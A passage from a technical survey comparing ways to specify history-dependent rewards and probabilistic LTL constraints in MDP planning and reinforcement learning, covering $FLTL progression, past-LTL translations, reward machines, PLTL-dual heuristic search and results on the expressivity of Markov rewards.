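A generator also produced random domains with a chosen degree of structure and uncertainty. The tests used no control formulas and gave LAO\* only a very crude estimate of future rewards, so they don't show how well the \$FLTL method or PLTLSTR(A) could perform with good control formulas or better estimates.

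The domain's dynamics had little effect on which method was fastest. On random problems with six propositions, run times rose slightly as the actions became less structured or more uncertain, but the ranking hardly changed. The exception was SPUDD-EXPON, where PLTLSTR did very badly when the reward was for reaching step $n$, in whatever state. On almost all other dynamics, PLTLSTR was the fastest method for this reward when $n$ was small. The agent can reach only a few of SPUDD-EXPON's states in $n$ steps. After step $n$, the \$FLTL formula has progressed to $\top$, so there is nothing left to track, but PLTLSTR still allows for a reward that can no longer come.

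The type of reward mattered much more. The table below covers the hand-made domains with 1 to 12 propositions. Its second column shows the size of the smallest equivalent MDP as a multiple of the original problem's size.

| When the reward arrives | Growth | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first time all $n$ propositions are true | constant | PLTLSTR(A) | PLTLMIN |
| when the propositions have held one after another, in a set order, from the start | linear in $n$ | \$FLTL | PLTLSTR |
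| whenever some $p_i$ is followed immediately by $p_{i+1}$ | polynomial in $n$ | PLTLSTR | \$FLTL |
| when all $n$ propositions were true $n$ steps ago | exponential in $n$ | PLTLSTR | PLTLMIN |

PLTLSTR was nearly always the fastest method until it ran out of memory. On the last reward in the table, it failed for larger $n$ while the other methods still worked. The \$FLTL method did best on formulas describing long sequences of events. The past-LTL translations split such a formula into subformulas and lose the order of events, which they must then recover by reasoning. Progression processes the events one at a time, so it keeps the order.

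The way a formula was written also affected speed. The condition that all $n$ propositions were true $n$ steps ago can be written as a single $\ominus^n$ in front of a conjunction, or as a conjunction of $n$ formulas that each start with $\ominus^n$. The two are equivalent, but the second has $n$ times as many temporal subformulas and slowed down every method.

PLTLMIN's preprocessing was nearly always worthwhile. PLTLSIM was often about ten times slower, and shrinking its MDP afterwards didn't help much, so Thiébaux and colleagues left it out of most of their results. They also found that PLTLMIN does not always produce the smallest MDP. In one example, the agent receives a reward of $r$ for each of $n$ propositions that was true one step ago. If exactly one was true, it makes no difference which, but PLTLMIN still creates separate expanded states for the different cases. The size of its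 MDP relative to the original grew linearly with $n$, while the \$FLTL method's MDP was at most three times the size of the original. A designer could make PLTLMIN produce the minimal MDP by writing one formula for "exactly one was true", another for "exactly two" and so on, but these formulas would be exponentially long.

### Unreachable triggers and goals

Many of the rewards in this literature are for responding to an event. Suppose the agent earns a reward if a goal $g$ holds exactly $k$ steps after a trigger $c$. In the two languages this is

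$$g \wedge \ominus^k c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\bigl(c \to \bigcirc^k(g \to \$)\bigr).$$

If $c$ can never happen, the \$FLTL formula progresses to itself at every step, so the method adds no expanded states, however complicated the goal is. The past-LTL methods still start with $\ominus^k c$ and its subformulas. PLTLMIN detects that these are irrelevant only after its computationally intensive pass over the states, PLTLSTR(A) detects it only after its reachability analysis, and plain PLTLSTR never detects it.

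An unreachable goal has the opposite effect. If $g$ is always false, regression immediately gives $\bot$, so the past-LTL methods have no history to store. Progression does not detect that $g$ is unreachable and still counts $k$ steps after every $c$.

The same difference appears when the agent could reach the trigger or the goal but has no good reason to. In ON/OFF with six propositions, Thiébaux and colleagues kept the reward for the response fixed and added a growing reward for avoiding either $c$ or $g$. The \$FLTL method's run time dropped sharply once avoiding $c$ brought more reward, and PLTLSTR's did so once avoiding $g$ brought more reward. PLTLMIN, which decides what to store before the search for a policy begins, was slow throughout.

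For such rewards, they recommend PLTLSTR if the goal is unlikely or costly to reach, and \$FLTL if the trigger is. They also recommend \$FLTL for long sequences and for many equal rewards. This advice is based on experiments in artificial domains, and they say that problems of more practical interest still need testing.

### The elevator

For a more concrete example, they adapted Miconic, a benchmark in which an elevator must take passengers to their floors. The only action is to service a floor, which lets waiting passengers board and those who have arrived get out. The reported runs had no randomness.

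In the simple version, the agent earns 50 the first time it delivers each passenger. PLTLSTR(A) was fastest on the smallest problems but soon ran out of memory, and the \$FLTL method eventually became the fastest. Even when the same passengers have arrived, the past-LTL methods keep separate states depending on who arrived last. The \$FLTL labels contain only the formulas for passengers not yet delivered, so these states merge. LAO\* could also skip pointless stops by using a simple estimate of future rewards, based on 50 for each remaining passenger, which saved time on the larger problems.

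The hard version adds 2 for taking a passenger non-stop, 5 for keeping a passenger with their supervisor throughout the ride, and 10 for taking a passenger in one direction only. For passenger $i$ with supervisor $j$, the main part of the supervision reward in past LTL is

$$\text{served}_i \wedge \ominus\boxminus\neg\text{served}_i \wedge \boxminus(\text{boarded}_i \to \text{boarded}_j),$$

where $\boxminus$ means "at every step so far". The designer can add such preferences without changing the description of the elevator, whereas the classical version of the problem needs extra actions and preconditions to monitor them. The \$FLTL method was again the fastest. Its MDP was only slightly smaller than PLTLMIN's, so most of the gain came from avoiding the work of minimisation.

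Thiébaux and colleagues acknowledge that they could solve only very small instances. In the 2000 planning competition, a classical planner called PROPPLAN had found optimal solutions to the hard version with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds, on a much less powerful machine. The temporal formulas made the preferences easier to write down, but the general method performed far worse than a specialised planner on a problem that both could express.

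### The 2004 competition

The team also entered NMRDPP in the first international competition for probabilistic planners, held in 2004. None of the problems had history-dependent rewards, so the results don't show how well the program handles them. The team had hoped to compare its solution methods on ordinary MDPs, but getting the program ready took so much work that they settled for one method, \$FLTL expansion followed by value iteration.

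They entered one version with control formulas, which give the planner human advice, and one without. The version with formulas came second in the hand-coded track, whose problems were variants of blocks world (stacking blocks) and logistics (delivering packages). For blocks world, the formulas made the planner put a block in its final position whenever possible, and otherwise move some block to the table. On the six goal-based problems from these domains, this version reached the goal in every run, while the version without formulas couldn't solve any of them.

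The version without advice came second on the problems outside blocks world and logistics, most of which the organisers had kept secret. It reached the goal in all runs of a travel problem, half the runs of a Tower of Hanoi variant and 30% of the runs of a driving problem with flat tyres.

### From formulas to automata

Later researchers replaced progressed formulas with finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and move between them according to what is true at each step. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, compare their approach directly with that of the 2006 paper. They write rewards in LTL$_f$, which is LTL on finite sequences, or in the more expressive LDL$_f$, which adds regular expressions. An LDL$_f$ reward often has the form $\langle\rho\rangle\mathit{end}$, meaning that the whole sequence so far matches the pattern $\rho$. In these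 patterns, a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means "repeated any number of times".

The reward for the first $p$ is $\langle(\neg p)^*; p\rangle\mathit{end}$. Its automaton needs three states: $q_0$ (no $p$ yet), $q_1$ (the first $p$ has just happened) and $q_2$ (the first $p$ is in the past). The agent gets the reward on reaching $q_1$. On the run that reaches $p$, leaves and comes back, the automaton and the progressed \$FLTL formula $f = \neg p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} (p \wedge \$)$ change together:

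| Step | $p$ true? | Formula afterwards | Automaton state afterwards | Reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | $f$ | $q_0$ | no |
| 1 | yes | $\top$ | $q_1$ | yes |
| 2 | no | $\top$ | $q_2$ | no |
| 3 | yes | $\top$ | $q_2$ | no |

Both store the only relevant fact about the past. With the automaton, the solver can look up the next state in a table instead of rewriting and simplifying a formula.

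Like past LTL, LTL$_f$ can express only star-free behaviours, but LDL$_f$ can express all regular ones. For example, the LDL$_f$ formula $\langle(p;p)^*\rangle\mathit{end}$ specifies a reward for an even number of states that all contain $p$. LDL$_f$ formulas can also be shorter. Brafman and colleagues give the example of rewarding a physician for repeatedly examining a patient ($a$) and updating the record ($b$), with an upload to the server ($c$) occasionally and always at the end. In LDL$_f$ this is $\langle((a;b)^*;c)^*\rangle\mathit{end}$, while the LTL$_f$ version needs five separate conditions.

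An expanded state now consists of the original state and the current state of each reward's automaton. The designer can add a reward by adding an automaton, without changing the others. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, though Brafman and colleagues say it is usually manageable. The solver can build the automata as it searches, or minimise them beforehand. Minimising them typically takes much less computation than PLTLMIN's pass over the whole state space, because the formulas are small compared with the MDP.

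Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is minimal, the combined MDP is minimal too, provided that the rewards for different formulas have to stay distinct. This condition fails when many rewards are equal, and the construction can then keep the same needless distinctions that PLTLMIN showed in the 2006 experiments. Because the automata are built from the formulas alone, they can also distinguish histories that the available actions make irrelevant. In a preliminary 2017 version, Brafman and colleagues also claimed blind minimality, but in 2018 they wrote that they could not claim it.

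### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the probabilities of its actions' outcomes and usually can't see how the reward works. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They propose writing it as a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards as it moves between states. The machine's input at each step is the set of propositions that a labelling function marks as true.

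Because the reward is attached to the transition, the machine that rewards the first occurrence of $p$ needs only two states. It stays in $u_0$ while $p$ is false. When $p$ becomes true, it moves to $u_1$, gives a reward of 1, and stays there. These states correspond exactly to the formulas $f$ and $\top$. In general, the reward is Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a machine state, as it is over expanded states in the planning work.

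Their learning algorithm, QRM, estimates a separate value function $q_u(s,a)$ for each machine state $u$. After the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm works out, for *every* $u$, what reward $r$ the machine would have given and which state $u'$ it would have entered. It then moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One real step therefore teaches the agent about every stage of the task. An agent that wanders into an office while learning to patrol a building also learns something about delivering coffee there. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, QRM converges to an optimal policy.

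Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, tested a simpler form of this method, CRM, on a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps per episode. A hierarchical method, which learned to reach each point separately, managed about 6 because it ran at full speed to one point without preparing to turn round. A standard learning algorithm that had the machine state but did not use the machine's structure was no better than random after 30 million steps. CRM did much worse on a second task, in which the robot had to pass several points in a row to reach a distant goal, and the hierarchical method did best. The extra updates also raised the average run time from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes on one set of tasks in a simulated crafting world.

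In this article, Toro Icarte and colleagues cite the 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, but not the 2006 paper. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues do cite the 2006 paper in *LTL and Beyond* (2019). They propose automatically translating rewards written in many languages into reward machines, so that one learning algorithm can handle them all. They say \$FLTL may be the only temporal logic on their list without a general translation into automata. According to Brafman and colleagues, however, Gretton had already shown that regular expressions can capture every reward-normal formula, so an automaton exists for each of those formulas.

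Recent work addresses some of the problems that Toro Icarte and colleagues left open. They had suggested going beyond regular languages, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by adding a stack, a form of memory with no fixed limit, to the reward machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) covers learning a reward machine from data when nobody has written one.

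*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses another open problem, how to handle mistakes by the labelling function. Even rare errors matter because the reward machine's later states depend on them. If a detector wrongly reports "coffee collected" at 1% of steps, there is a 63% chance that within 100 steps the machine changes state although no coffee has been collected. From then on, the agent's rewards are based on a history that never happened. NMRDPP avoids this problem by assuming that the agent always knows the true state.

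*RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a task description in ordinary language and produces a reward machine tied to what the agent sees. The user does not have to write formal notation, but the description can still leave something out. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that reward machines do not generally protect against harmful side effects that the designer forgets to penalise. In their coffee example, the agent avoids breaking the decorations on its way to the office only because the designer wrote the decorations into the machine.

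## Rewards, probability bounds and what they can specify

A history-dependent reward, whether written as a formula or as a reward machine, gives the agent a single number to maximise on average. With such a reward, a designer who wants a robot to stay out of a flooded area in at least 95% of runs has to express this as a penalty and guess its size. The method in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) lets the designer state the probability directly.

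Thiébaux had already worked on temporal formulas that a plan must satisfy. Kabanza and Thiébaux (2005), in *Search Control in Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*, consider a care robot that must walk Mrs Smith to the bathroom, then get her a coffee, and pass on a message if it meets the nurse on the way. The planner TLPlan could not use its human-written advice on such goals, because the advice referred to a fixed set of goal states. Their method turns the formula into an automaton and extracts a series of ordinary goals from it during planning, so the existing advice applies to each in turn. This can be shortsighted. For example, the robot might miss the advantage of using the bathroom nearest the kitchen, where it has to go next. Actions in that paper always succeed, so a plan either satisfies the formula or doesn't. When outcomes are random, there may be no policy that guarantees the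 formula, and a bound on the probability of satisfying it becomes useful.

### Cost, goal and probability bounds

The 2018 paper starts from a stochastic shortest path problem, or SSP, in which every action has a positive cost and the agent must reach one of a set of goal states. The designer adds LTL formulas $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_k$, each with an interval $z_i$ for its probability. This is probabilistic LTL, which the papers of 2018 and 2021 abbreviate PLTL, the 2006 paper's abbreviation for past LTL. The planner looks for a policy that

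- reaches the goal with probability 1;
- keeps the probability of each $\psi_i$ within $z_i$;
- has the lowest expected cost of all policies that do both.

If no policy meets the first two conditions, the planner reports failure.

A run ends at the goal, but LTL normally describes infinite sequences, so Baumgartner and colleagues evaluate each formula as if the last state repeated forever. Unlike \$FLTL, their language allows unrestricted negation and "eventually". The planner gives no rewards during the run, so it can wait until the run ends to check whether the formula holds.

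During a run, progression keeps track of what remains to be satisfied. Suppose a robot, Eve, must visit rooms 1, 2 and 3, which is written $\Diamond r_1 \wedge \Diamond r_2 \wedge \Diamond r_3$, where $\Diamond$ means "eventually". If she starts in room 2, the formula progresses to $\Diamond r_1 \wedge \Diamond r_3$, and after she visits room 1 only $\Diamond r_3$ is left. If the run ends without a visit to room 3, the formula is false. The progressed formulas serve as the policy's memory. An expanded state $t$ pairs an original state with one progressed formula per constraint, much as in the 2006 translation, and the policy assigns a probability to each action in each expanded state.

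The result is a cost-constrained SSP, a type of problem in which planners already minimise one cost while limiting others, such as fuel or money. Baumgartner and colleagues add one artificial cost per formula, which is 0 for every action and 1 at the goal if the formula holds. Its expected value is the probability that the formula holds, so a limit on the expected cost also limits that probability.

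A linear program can then find the best policy. Its variables $x_{t,a}$ are the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in expanded state $t$. Let $\text{out}(t) = \sum_a x_{t,a}$ be the expected number of departures from $t$, and let $\text{in}(t)$ be the expected number of arrivals, computed from the $x$ values and the transition probabilities. Mallett, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2021), in *Progression Heuristics for Planning with Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, write the program in essentially this form:

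$$\min_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{t,a} x_{t,a}\,C(a)$$

subject to

$$\text{out}(t) - \text{in}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t = t_0\\ 0 & \text{for other non-goal } t\end{cases} \qquad \sum_{t \in G} \text{in}(t) = 1 \qquad \sum_{t \in T_i} \text{in}(t) \in z_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

Here $C(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, $t_0$ the expanded starting state, $G$ the set of expanded goal states, and $T_i$ the goal states in which $\psi_i$ holds. The first constraint models the agent as one unit of flow that enters at the start and must leave every state it enters. The second requires all the flow to reach the goal, and the third enforces the probability bounds. The policy takes action $a$ in state $t$ with probability $x_{t,a}/\text{out}(t)$.

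### Two routes

An added example shows how a bound differs from a penalty. Route A costs 4 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent through a hazard. Route B costs 10 and has no hazard. Both reach the goal, and the designer requires $\Box\neg h$, "never enter the hazard", with probability at least 0.95. The linear program is

$$\min\ 4x_A + 10x_B \quad\text{with}\quad x_A + x_B = 1, \quad 0.9\,x_A + x_B \ge 0.95.$$

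The solution is $x_A = x_B = 0.5$. The agent tosses a fair coin, enters the hazard in 5% of runs and pays 7 on average. Other bounds give other mixes:

| Required probability of avoiding the hazard | Share of runs on Route A | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 4 |
| 95% | 50% | 7 |
| 99% | 10% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 |

If a penalty of $\lambda$ for entering the hazard replaces the bound, Route A has an expected cost of $4 + 0.1\lambda$ and Route B still has a cost of 10. The agent always takes A if $\lambda$ is below 60 and always takes B if it is above. At exactly 60, both routes and every mix of them have an expected cost of 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the half-and-half mix.

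The designer may not want this mix. The bound applies to the policy before the coin toss. If the toss selects Route A, the agent's chance of entering the hazard is 10%, twice the limit. The agent also takes as much risk as the bound allows, because extra safety brings no reward. A designer who objects to the coin toss could allow only deterministic policies, and Route B would then be the only way to meet the 95% bound. This restriction makes planning harder in general. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, show that deciding whether a policy can meet a set of such bounds takes polynomial time in the number of states if policies may randomise, but is NP-complete if they may not.

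### Searching part of the product

Researchers in automated verification had already solved similar problems with model checkers, programs that check a system against a formal specification. PRISM, a leading model checker, turns each formula into a deterministic automaton, combines the automata with every state of the problem, and solves a linear program over the whole product. Building the automata and working with the whole product can both be infeasible. In one of the 2018 test problems, the deterministic automaton for a single formula had 29,979 states, while a non-deterministic automaton for the same formula had 13.

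Baumgartner and colleagues build the product during the search rather than in advance. Their algorithm, PLTL-dual, solves a linear program over the states expanded so far, adds the successors of the fringe states that the resulting policy reaches, and repeats until all the flow ends at real goals. Estimates guide the search beyond the fringe. The cost estimate must never be too high, nor the probability estimates too low, or the search could discard the best policy. An upper limit on a formula's probability becomes a lower limit on the probability of its negation, so overestimates are enough for both ends of an interval.

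The paper also claimed a theoretical advantage over model checkers, which can need time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. Theorem 4 gave a singly exponential limit for the new method. Baumgartner and colleagues later reported in a correction that the theorem is wrong, because they had overlooked a problem with how the method rewrites formulas during progression. A correct algorithm has higher complexity, so the case for the method rests on its performance in practice. The theorems on soundness (any policy the method returns is optimal and meets the bounds) and completeness (it finds one if one exists) still hold. The experimental results also stand, because the program had always used the correct version.

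### Experiments

The 2018 tests used two invented domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In Factory, a line of 2 to 8 machines makes a part in stages. Some machines are cheaper to run but fail 20% of the time. Two formulas that must hold with probability 1 govern the order in which the machines start and stop. In Wall-e, two robots move around a corridor with 4 to 7 rooms under five constraints. For example, the robots must meet with probability at least 0.5 and, once they have met, must stay together with probability 1. With probability at least 0.8, Wall-e must not visit any room twice, except possibly the last.

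The heuristic search methods outperformed PRISM in both domains. Without probability estimates to guide the search, progressed formulas worked better than automata as memory in Wall-e, where they were 25% faster with seven rooms, and the two tied in Factory. But the only available estimates came from automata, and they added more computation as the automata grew. The estimate for one Wall-e constraint, whose automaton had 112 states, accounted for about 40% of the variables in the final linear program. The best method overall used the estimates only for automata with fewer than 100 states.

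Mallett and colleagues therefore derived estimates from the progressed formulas themselves. Their projection heuristic keeps only some of the problem's variables and assumes that every condition on the others is satisfied. The decomposition heuristic also splits the formula, adding the probabilities of alternatives and averaging those of joint requirements. This gives a crude estimate that is never too low. For instance, if two requirements have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7, although the probability that both hold can't exceed 0.6.

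The 2021 tests had a 20-minute limit. On the largest Wall-e problems the older methods could solve, which had six and seven rooms, the better of the two heuristics was at least ten times faster. The decomposition heuristic solved every run with up to 15 rooms. On Factory problems with seven or eight machines, the projection heuristic was 10 to 100 times faster than the other planners, and it was the only method to solve problems with nine. The decomposition heuristic did worse in Factory than using no probability estimate.

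A third domain, Priority Search, was less favourable. A robot looks for disaster victims on a grid where each cell may contain one with probability $p$. It must search every uncertain cell, start with a danger zone, and, with probability at least 0.8, stay in the zone for no more than two steps. PRISM beat both heuristics on the three easiest settings. They caught up only when the researchers told them by hand to keep track of the robot's position:

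| Grid and $p$ | PRISM | Projection heuristic with the robot's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, 0.25 | 1.72 s | 4.15 s |
| 4 × 4, 0.5 | 57.6 s | 32.3 s |
| 4 × 4, 0.75 | none solved | 75% solved, 265 s |
| 5 × 5, 0.25 | 34.7 s | 40.4 s |
| 5 × 5, 0.5 | none solved | 70% solved, 330 s |
| 5 × 5, 0.75 | none solved | 15% solved, 503 s |

The times are averages over the runs each method solved. Searching only part of the product clearly helps on the harder problems, but even these are small. The 15-room Wall-e problem has 870 states before adding the memory needed to track the formulas, and the nine-machine Factory problems have about 262,000. Mallett and colleagues point out that PRISM can handle a wider class of problems, including ones without a goal state.

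### What a Markov reward cannot express

The two-route example suggests that some requirements can't be turned into rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this question for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Under each definition, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

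A small added example shows how this can happen. A machine alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and in each state the agent presses the left or the right button. The acceptable policies are the two that always press the same button. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of what it earns in the first state and what it earns in the second, so

$$V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}) = V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left}).$$

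The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a problem has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. One of their examples is maximising one reward while keeping the other above a threshold, which has the same form as the two-route problem. No single Markov reward reproduces that example's ranking, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the threshold.

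Risk aversion raises a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a curved utility function of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function of another reward's total across all possible sequences.

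These results depend on what counts as expressing a task. If the task is a single deterministic policy that ignores history, some Markov reward always makes it optimal, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best one, so the order of the imperfect policies matters too. This argument is weaker for a planner that finds an exact optimum. But even then, no reward makes the half-and-half mix the only optimal policy.

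### How far adding history helps

The usual reply is that these theorems hold the state fixed, but a designer can add whatever history the reward needs by expanding the states or using a reward machine. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds this history for goals about infinite runs by combining the environment with an automaton.

The reply works for the two buttons. If the state records the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing it again favours exactly the acceptable policies. The reply can also work for risk aversion. If the state includes the running total, the designer can give a reward equal to the square root of the total at the end of the run. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. The drawback is a larger state, since a running total can take many values.

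A history-dependent reward cannot specify the probability bound. The value of any reward, however much history it uses, is an average over runs, so the half-and-half mix is always worth exactly the average of Route A and Route B and never more than both. If the agent makes many trips, a history-dependent reward could favour alternating between the routes, but the designer would first have to work out that each route should be used for half the trips.

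*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account, in which policies may depend on the whole history of observations. According to Abel and Ho's summary of the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time. One of the four, independence, requires that if B is better than A, mixing some A into B cannot improve it. The 95% bound breaks this rule. Route B is better than Route A because A violates the bound, but the mix is better than B because it meets the bound at a lower cost. Someone who regards independence as a requirement of rationality could take this as an objection to probability bounds rather than to rewards.

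History-dependent rewards don't help with some other kinds of task either. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. For each known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in all environments. They note that LTL has the same limitation, because it describes only what happens in a run. A bound on the probability of an LTL formula therefore doesn't capture the instruction directly.

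Rewards can measure amounts, such as how many deliveries a robot makes, whereas a formula is only true or false of a run. They also suit agents that operate indefinitely, while the 2018 method needs a goal at which each run ends. Abel and Ho list constrained objectives and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, but warn that a goal's wording can produce unintended behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to improve on yesterday's time, and doesn't mind getting slower, does best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again, like the agent that undid $p$ in order to achieve it again.

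### What the designer still has to supply

Both approaches share some requirements for specifying goals. These requirements are inferred from how the methods work, and Thiébaux does not state them in these papers.

The formula $\Box\neg h$ rules out only what $h$ stands for, so the designer has to choose the right propositions. If $h$ means "in the flooded street", the policy can meet a 100% bound and still take the agent across a bridge that is about to collapse.

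Someone also has to make sure that the agent can tell when a proposition is true, which the planning papers assume. A detector's errors can cause a policy to violate a probability bound, just as they can cause a reward machine to give the wrong rewards. Suppose the 10% risk on Route A came from records of a sensor that misses half of all entries into the hazard. The true risk would then be 20%, and the half-and-half mix would enter the hazard in 10% of runs, twice what the designer allowed, even though the planner calculated that the policy meets the bound.

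Finally, people have to set the numbers. In the two-route example, they must decide whether raising the bound from 95% to 99% is worth an increase in expected cost from 7 to 9.4. Some of Thiébaux's later work helps people see such trade-offs before they decide. In *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023) compute a set of policies that covers the best available trade-offs between several objectives, so nobody has to fix the limits beforehand. Steinmetz and colleagues show users which requirements exclude each other. In their flight-planning example, one policy avoids thunderstorms with a probability of about 0.78, the highest possible, but avoids heavy traffic with a probability of only 0.168. Another avoids thunderstorms with a probability of 0.752 and heavy traffic with a probability of 0.36.
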